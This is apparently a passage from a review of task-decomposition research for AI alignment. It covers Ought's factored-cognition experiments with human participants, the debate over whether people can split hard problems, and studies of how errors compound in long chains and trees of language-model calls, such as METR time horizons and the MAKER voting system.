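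The last problem asks for a count of numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program used a row of true-or-false marks to track which digits a number had already used, and one line wrongly set the mark for the first digit to false. A number like 9876543210 could then appear to lack its 9. The bug was still there when the last player stopped, and Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure. They don't report when it first appeared. If it was there from the start and each of the 40 later players had a 10% chance of finding it, its chance of surviving was only 1.5%. Either it appeared late, or a typical player's chance of finding it was much lower than 10%.

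A player's recollection suggests why. Some turns began with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and reading the notes could use up the whole ten minutes. The best turns began with a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the program. If this is typical, people who don't know the whole program can write new pieces of it more easily than they can repair it.

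Goldhaber and Evans conclude that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but they made no rigorous comparison, and players might improve with practice. Ought had already noted, when 98 people had signed up, that some of them could not have solved the problems alone either. Players also needed several turns to learn that laying groundwork for the next person helped more than rushing ahead. Ought suggested writing tests for each subproblem so that later players would not have to assume that a stranger's code worked.

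### Trees that would not finish

Ought built a web application called Mosaic for experiments with trees of questions. Participants see one question at a time and can answer it or break it into subquestions for other people. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations used it in seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Ought reports that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

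The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on the number of characters that each person could read and write. Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full information who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative to split. Oracles save a lot of work, but they replace a subtree, including any errors it would have produced, with an expert's answer. Success with oracles would therefore be weak evidence about how errors build up over many levels.

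In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants produce answers in pieces (for example, listing all the nouns in a sentence) to having them judge finished answers in pieces (for example, deciding which of two lists of nouns was better). Ought calls the new task factored evaluation. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), producing an answer to any interesting question had required extremely large trees of subtasks, and judging an answer is often easier than finding one. Judgments are also more useful for training an AI system that can't imitate people exactly, because they indicate which of its imperfect attempts are better.

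The new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One answered honestly, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts again gave competing answers to each. A different judge then chose between those answers under the same rules. The experts could lie about anything except what the text said and where it said it.

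If every judge asks all six questions, a tree two levels deep has 42 subquestions. One real tree also reached 42 subquestions. Over more than two months, 22 people completed 195 assignments on it without reaching a final answer. Ought responded by having the experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as debaters follow one path through an argument.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method works reliably. Ought had hoped that playing to win would lead people to good strategies, but players mostly found tricks that suited the rules or the album reviews. Skilled participants also made mistakes that let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to give each piece of work to several people and have them vote. It also decided to develop strategies itself and start again with very small trees.

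### Forty-nine arguments about films

An experiment that Ought published in January 2020 used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. They then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step of the argument.

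Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges assessed whether quotes supported a subclaim, and others assessed whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Nobody was supposed to see more than one step. The 49 arguments that Ought analysed averaged 4.2 steps at depth 2, and the judges gave 2,722 probabilities in total.

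Ought combined these judgments using a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree seems valid. To decide whether a step seemed valid, Ought sorted the judgments of that step from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen position and checked whether it exceeded a chosen threshold. The table gives the results for the positions and thresholds that worked best at each depth.

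| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that are true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Accuracy seems to rise with depth, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the combination of settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. With thousands of combinations and so few trees, some will do well by luck. Depth 0 gives a rough idea of how much luck can add, because judges had no evidence there and performed at chance. The best setting still reached an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

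Ought also says that its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ. From depth 1 to depth 2, the method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one. The sets compared aren't identical, since the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of 49. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges could read up to 400.

The best setting for depth 2 took almost the lowest judgment of each step and required it to exceed 23%. A tree had about 32 judgments on average, and unlike in a majority vote, a single very sceptical one could be enough to reject the claim. This caution helped because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average judgment was above 50% even when the claim was false. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy dropped to 0.55.

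Cautious judges also reject a larger share of true arguments as the tree grows. If the steps of a true argument failed independently, a recall of 0.42 would mean that the judges wrongly rejected about 19% of the steps, and an argument with 20 such steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Larger trees would therefore need much more reliable judgments.

### A misleading quote and a missing paragraph

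To study the mistakes, Ought used a less extreme setting, with a 50% threshold for the 25th-percentile judgment. It lists nine false claims that the method accepted and 12 true ones that it rejected, although its published accuracy of 0.59 for this setting fits eight accepted false claims rather than nine.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert defending it used two quotes, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other describing "a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who read only these quotes could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. But the evidence for this was scattered across the review, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters for quotes. Additional judges would have seen the same quotes and probably made the same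 mistake.

In the case of the activists, the short slices hid evidence against a false claim. Slices can also hide support for a true claim when a reviewer praises a film without saying so. One review describes how a decent woman called Ruth puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. It is hard to tell much about the film's quality from any one sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. If an expert claims that the reviewer likes the film, a judge who sees only one or two of these sentences has little reason to agree.

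Judges made some mistakes when combining subclaims. One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic view of history. Because rebuttals had to be quotes, the opposing expert could not point out that this link was missing.

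Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted, and the steps were too complex in eight of the nine. Ought proposes simpler steps, which require larger trees, and rebuttals written as claims. It also proposes more depth for indirect evidence, such as the paragraph about Ruth, but it tested none of these remedies. All except the rebuttals add steps, and under the weakest-link rule each added step is another chance to reject a true claim.

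The sample favoured the method in some ways. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The arguments were also too short to leave much room for the obfuscated arguments that had caused problems for debate.

### Can people split hard problems at all?

These experiments left open whether most hard problems have a good split that people can find. In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the answer was already clear from working life, though he called his post a rant and warned that it was harsher than his considered view. His main evidence was that businesses struggle to divide intellectual work well despite strong financial reasons to do so. For example, he expects a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law to write a worse contract together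 than one person who knows both, even though people have had centuries to solve this problem.

Wentworth argues that an alignment strategy based on splitting problems has to work for nearly every subproblem, since one that people can't split well may ruin the result. He accepts that some work divides well, as on assembly lines. A commenter with experience of hardware design gave an example of work that doesn't. Ten people on a team had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. The commenter thought the project would collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced those ten.

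Wentworth also described how a very large tree could make errors worse. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores the question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and argues for it persuasively. The next person up may pass this on. In a huge tree, there would be many such messages, and people would pass the most persuasive ones furthest up, whether or not they were true. This could happen without anyone having bad intentions. Ordinary mistakes can get lost when someone summarizes an answer, but people would choose to pass these messages on. None of Ought's experiments had a tree large enough to test this.

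Several people disputed the comparison with companies. Wei Dai, who is sceptical of the approach, pointed out that economists usually explain inefficiency by conflicts of interest, which copies of one worker would not have. Wentworth replied that he had seen coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who shared a goal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that a tree of AI workers can use a much more elaborate procedure than a human organisation, because designers have to teach it to only one model, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth found this convincing but thought that, if so, people should already be testing such procedures on humans.

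Shah also argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no company can. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Von Neumann's results point to another difficulty, because extra levels make a noisy tree less reliable unless each corrects more errors than it adds.

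Relay is weak evidence in this dispute because a defender and a critic both expected it to go badly. Wentworth heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem. Shah had expected something similar before anyone played. For one hard problem, he predicted that the chain would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would work out the answer without using the earlier notes. Prize Strings also shows that players sometimes built on each other's work.

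Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a deeper objection in 2018. He imagined workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and work for only one day, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. The one obvious way he saw was for the workers to follow rules that together run a program none of them understands. He argued that their good judgment would then be of little use, because none of them could see that the program was doing something wrong.

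Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a question-answering program that learned from how a person answered two small examples. It could then evaluate any expression in the lambda calculus, a simple formal language that can express any computation. In principle, answering small questions is therefore enough to run any program, but this does not show that the people answering them would notice a mistake in the program.

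Christiano replied that he planned to start with weak agents that don't pursue harmful goals and combine them in ways that don't introduce such goals, since he did not expect a system to be safe just because its parts are. He believed that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how far people can decompose intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which they expected different results. Ought's experiments did not provide such a test, since SAT questions and film reviews contain no concept that would take the participants more than a day to learn.

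Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, conceded part of Yudkowsky's point, calling it "a bit of a sleight of hand" that his examples had shown simple splits, such as breaking an estimate into factors. For problems far beyond the supervisor's abilities, people would have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right. He also defended the small scale of the human trials, which were meant to improve a set-up that changed from week to week. He thought that scaling up any early version would have been a mistake. Another defence is that Ought chose ambitious tasks because success on them would have supported a case for safety, so failure does not show that factored cognition is impossible. This is reasonable, but it means that the programme could have produced strong evidence only in favour of factored cognition, and it did not produce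 any.

### What Ought did next

Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) to ask whether there were further results, because the published ones did not seem very conclusive to him. Ought had planned deeper trees and longer texts, but moved to forecasting in 2020 and then to Elicit, an AI tool that finds and summarises academic papers. In 2022, Stuhlmüller explained that choosing a task for the human trials had been about as hard as choosing a method. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the method was at fault or the task was still too complicated. The findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

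Ought had been trying to replace its participants with models since 2019. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions that combine several facts, such as which part an actress from one film played in another. The system looked up the subquestions on Google and answered about 30% of the original questions correctly. On estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, the model's splits matched those of people only 15% of the time.

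Stuhlmüller described Elicit as a continuation of the human experiments. Elicit splits a scientific question into subquestions, finds papers on each, answers the subquestions from the papers' abstracts and combines the answers. In 2022 Stuhlmüller announced that his team had also used chains of model calls to assess the evidence in randomised trials. The team released the software with a tutorial. Ought later turned Elicit into an independent company, which raised $9 million, according to Ought's *Updates*.

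Using models as workers removed the long waits for participants, but the models still made errors. In 2022, Stuhlmüller considered models "barely capable enough" to stand in for crowd workers, though later models have surpassed that level. He also said that Elicit misrepresented its sources about 10% of the time, which he called unacceptable. If an answer relied on ten summaries with that error rate, and the errors were independent, at least one summary would be wrong 65% of the time.

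## Experiments on how long models work before an error

Chains are the simplest split tasks because nobody has to merge results. Ought's Relay was a chain of people, but it ran only once for each problem. A language model can repeat the same chain hundreds of times at little cost, so researchers can measure how success changes with the chain's length and plant errors to see how they affect later steps.

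### Multiplication, puzzles and towers

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking any two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it almost perfect on the sizes it was trained on but did not help with larger ones.

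Dziri and colleagues also had models write out their working and compared each step with the correct one. Almost all the early steps were correct, but the share of fully correct steps dropped sharply in later ones. Errors carried over from earlier steps usually outnumbered new ones. In two of the tasks, models often reached a correct result despite an earlier error. When they multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82% of their correct answers followed working that contained an error. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many answers. If so, the written steps did not always produce the answer, and mistakes in them need not have affected it.

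Their theoretical argument is more general. Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and c the probability that a step returns to the right result when its input is wrong. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

and it approaches c/(ε + c) as the chain grows. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong input would have to lead to the right output by chance. With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, success falls to 1%. If c is also 1%, the limit is 50%, as in von Neumann's memory unit. But if c is 9%, success never drops below 90%, however long the chain. Whether a chain collapses therefore depends on how often it recovers. Chance recoveries are rare in long multiplication, but a model that tests its program and fixes the bugs may recover often.

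A dispute in 2025 concerned the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, for the complete list of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate plummeted to zero beyond that. Shojaee and colleagues called the models' apparent reasoning an "illusion of thinking".

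Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The models had followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed, so they evidently knew it and made a mistake carrying it out. But a constant error rate per move would not explain such a sudden collapse. If a model solved six disks (63 moves) 80% of the time, the same error rate would let it solve seven disks 64% of the time and eight disks 41% of the time. Either errors became more frequent as the answer got longer, or something else ended the attempts, such as a limit on length.

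Newer models can follow much longer chains. When Sinha and colleagues tested simple additions, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one reply, about twice the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Addition is a different task, so this result does not establish how well GPT-5 would do on the puzzle.

### A half-life for AI agents

Most useful work does not consist of identical, countable steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model may need much less time. METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model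 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours.

A simple explanation comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, whatever it has done so far. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon T is the agent's half-life. The agent completes a task of length t with probability

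2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This pattern could arise if a long task consists of many subtasks that all have to succeed, with little chance of repairing one that fails.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the half-life. If a model succeeds half the time at 27 hours, it should succeed 80% of the time at about 8.7 hours and 99% of the time at 23 minutes. If the horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

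Ord's formula fitted METR's data from early 2025 fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given the same 50% horizon, Ord's formula puts the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. Ord found that his curve fitted six models roughly as well as METR's curve, which has one more adjustable number.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord calculated that a constant hazard would give them 6% at 12 hours, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that METR's human curve mixes people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

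*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the same data without compounding. It treats the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty, much like a chess player's rating. In its simplest form, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly. This is weak support, though, because METR read both horizons off a fitted curve of essentially this shape. When a task is split, checking each small step should help a lot if long tasks fail because small mistakes add up, but it may not help much if they fail because they contain something difficult.

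### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time. The curve gives the probability of success as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have worked without failing. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this conclusion and dropped his assumption that the hazard is constant.

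The table compares what three curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on tasks of 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 20% |
| Difficulty rating, h/(h + t) | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 20% |

Hamilton's curve fit seven models better, and METR's fit seven others better. The curves disagree most about very reliable work, where there is the least data. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not report a 99% horizon because this would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

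Even a perfect fit with κ below 1 would not show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent's half-life is ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, with a constant hazard within each task. If all the results were plotted on one curve, the failure rate would appear to fall from 28% in the first hour to 7% in the ninth, because by then nearly all the surviving attempts would be on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

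A model's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have the same result on only 3% of these tasks.

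Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses such repeated runs to separate the two effects. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. The test therefore measures how often two runs at the same task both succeed, then finds the factor by which tasks must be longer for a single run to succeed at that same rate. A factor of 2 indicates a constant hazard, a larger factor indicates a falling one, and a smaller factor indicates a rising one. Differences between tasks do not affect this comparison as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

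For the most capable models, the typical factor was about 1.3 in METR's older data and 1.4 in the newer data, which suggests a rising hazard. No model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 2. For all five top models in the older data, the interval was entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR started at different times. The newer data are less clear, because none of the ten top models had an interval entirely below 2 when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR timed with people.

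So little evidence remains for a falling hazard, but the case for a rising one depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Errors may compound as a task goes on, or a ten-hour task may be more than ten times as hard for a model as a one-hour task, for reasons unrelated to its earlier mistakes. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations.

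Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for models, while above and below that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. The human times are also uncertain. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the doubling time. The longest horizons are especially imprecise. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

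These horizons also apply only to work that is hard to divide. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another. A wide, shallow tree of independent readings could therefore take a person far more than 27 hours without any single reading exceeding the model's horizon.

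### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose length they could change without making any step harder. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out instructions.

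If a model has a constant accuracy of p per step and makes no corrections, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5/ln p steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Because a small gain in single-step accuracy can make the chain ten times longer, Sinha and colleagues argue against treating small gains on short tests as a sign that progress is slowing.

In the experiment, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would be enough to explain this, but when Sinha and colleagues measured the turns separately, accuracy fell as the chain went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong,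 so inherited errors can't explain the fall.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model sees. When they replaced every mistake with the right total, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the record alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong totals. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it is compounding error in the strict sense, because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a record full of wrong sums leads it to produce another.

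Larger models lasted for more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning. In reasoning models, however, earlier mistakes in the record did not affect accuracy. These models could also do many more steps in a single reply. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one reply, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps corresponds to about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

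This weakens the case for treating self-conditioning as a permanent feature of language models, but it does not show that reasoning models are immune in realistic work. A wrong running total does no harm when the only task is to add the next number correctly. But every later step has to build on a false assumption in a design document, and a model can reason carefully from it to a wrong conclusion.

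### A million moves without an error

Another way to stop a model from being misled by its own mistakes is to hide its history. Meyerson and colleagues did this with MAKER, a system that solves the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. Each call contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and only these carry over to the next call. When Meyerson and colleagues tested various models this way, the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, which supports the view that the long answers were part of the problem in the earlier tests.

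At roughly one mistake per 1,000 moves, a single call for each move would still produce about a thousand mistakes. MAKER therefore asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong replies agree with each other. Take any series of votes in which the right answer ends up k ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a series in which the wrong answer ends up k ahead. The second series contains k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Since this is true of every such series, the vote picks the right answer with probability

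1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For s steps in a row, the probability that all are right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

With 99% accuracy per reply and 1,048,575 moves, the probability of success is practically zero at k = 2, 34% at k = 3 and 99% at k = 4. Raising k by one allows a chain about 99 times as long with the same reliability. Voting requires accuracy per reply to be above one half, which is much easier to meet than von Neumann's limit of one error in six, because a computer counts the votes without mistakes.

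By the same calculation, very small steps are better. If each call had to produce 100 moves instead of one, a smaller share of replies would be entirely correct, and Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that reaching a 95% chance of solving the puzzle would cost about twice as much. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

MAKER also discards suspicious replies, those longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or not in the required format, and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when a program tried to repair badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies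 lowered it.

With k = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Voting settled most moves after three replies. After that, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, though one move took 18 rounds.

### How far the method carries

That one move shows a weakness in the formula, which uses the same p for every step. On a move where the right answer and one wrong answer are equally likely, a vote with k = 3 takes nine valid replies on average and is right half the time. If the wrong answer has a 60% chance, the vote picks it 77% of the time, so one such move would cut the chance of a perfect run to 23%. A larger k makes this worse, and at k = 10 the wrong answer wins 98% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few moves were so much harder than the rest. They suggest rewording the instructions between votes so that an unlucky phrasing does not skew every reply.

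Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, and they say the experiment tests execution, not insight. Voting could not have corrected a wrong strategy. The steps also formed a single chain, so there were no separate results to merge.

Each move had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could check whether two replies agreed. Where replies are worded freely, another model could judge whether they mean the same, as Meyerson and colleagues propose, but its mistakes could make the vote count wrong. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the error rate beforehand by comparing replies with the known solution, and so choose a large enough k. That isn't possible for someone who is splitting a task because nobody knows the answer.

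Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend MAKER to tasks without a given plan. In a pilot, they used some model calls to propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, others to vote on the proposals, others to solve the smallest pieces, and a last group to vote on how to combine the results. This turns the chain of calls into a tree. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but this is still a tidy task because every product has one right answer.

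### Runs that fail together

MAKER's success depended on errors that rarely coincided. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never made a mistake on the same move. This is only weak evidence that errors are independent, because each run made only about ten mistakes. Independent errors would almost never coincide in such a small sample, but even if one mistake in ten were certain to recur, the expected number of coincidences would be only one. The full run had a hundred times as many moves, enough to reveal the difficult ones.

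On METR's longer tasks, runs of the same model usually fail together. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon had mixed results. If runs on those tasks had an even chance of success, the correlation between two runs would be about 0.67, and even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 1.5 independent votes. Choosing the best of many runs could then raise success only from a half to two thirds.

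The correlation between runs seems to come mainly from the tasks. Zhao compared runs that METR had started together, which might share a technical fault, with runs started at different times, and found no clear difference in how often they agreed, though the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, estimated that tasks must be about 2.4 times shorter for four runs in a row to succeed half the time than for a single run to do so. With a constant hazard and no difference in difficulty between tasks of the same length, they would have to be four times shorter. An agent is therefore more likely to succeed repeatedly at one task than it would be if its runs were independent, but a second attempt is less likely to succeed after the first has failed.

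Sinha and colleagues also tried combining several parallel replies from a smaller model on the running-totals task, but this did not match the gains from using a larger model. Meyerson and colleagues expect that giving different roles to different models would make errors less correlated. However, different models shared mistakes in Kim and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the benefit would be limited. Nobody has yet measured how often different models fail at the same step of a long chain, which designers of such systems would need to know.

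## Experiments that split tasks into trees of model calls

People wrote the strategy that MAKER followed, and a program only had to compare its replies. Most complex work also requires finding a good split and combining results that differ. Language models can attempt both, and some early attempts copied methods from crowdsourcing.

### Crowd workflows with models as workers

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviews 107 papers, 68 on crowds and 39 on sequences of model calls. Both groups of papers describe errors that cascade from step to step and pieces that don't fit together. The remedies are also similar: smaller steps, several attempts at the same step, and separate checking steps. In the closest earlier project, students of Wu and colleagues rebuilt six crowd workflows with models. Grunde-McLaughlin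 and colleagues rebuilt three: one sorted items into a taxonomy, one shortened text in the manner of Soylent, and one wrote short stories. Raters preferred these stories to ones a model wrote from a single prompt.

The steps of a crowd workflow transfer to models more easily than the variety of its workers. CrowdForge collected twenty outlines for an article about an oil spill from writers with different knowledge and habits, so it had different ideas to merge. Twenty samples from one model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, and they may all follow the same plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the story workflow needed more explicit support to produce varied ideas with models than with a crowd. A designer can ask each call for something different, but this does not guarantee independent errors, and it did not make majority voting effective in *Model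 Capability Dominates*.

Checking is also harder to reproduce with models. Soylent could give the checking to different people, but a second call to the same model is not independent of the first in the way a second person would be. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that models have limited ability to check their own output, and they recommend building checks into the structure of the workflow. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but this may not reduce shared errors, since more accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

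### When splitting starts to pay

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) let a single model build and solve the whole tree. Their method works as follows:

1. The model either declares a problem simple enough to solve directly or splits it into subproblems.
2. Each subproblem goes through the same procedure. The model sees only its description and not the problems above it, so the description has to contain all the necessary data.
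3. If a subproblem needs the result of another, its description contains a placeholder, and a program later fills in the result.
4. The model merges the solutions level by level. At each merge it sees the parent problem, the subproblems and their solutions.

They tested this with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, on lists of words. One task was to pick out a certain letter from each word and join the letters. Another was to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list. For comparison, they also had the model solve each whole problem several times and choose the most consistent answer, so that both methods used similar amounts of computation.

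Splitting did not help with short lists. It overtook the other method somewhere between 10 and 20 words on the letter task and between five and seven words on the reversal task. When the instructions included worked examples of the letter task, splitting overtook it only between 20 and 50 words. The comparison may favour splitting slightly, because the other method relied on the model to judge which whole answer was most consistent, when a program could have counted identical answers without error.

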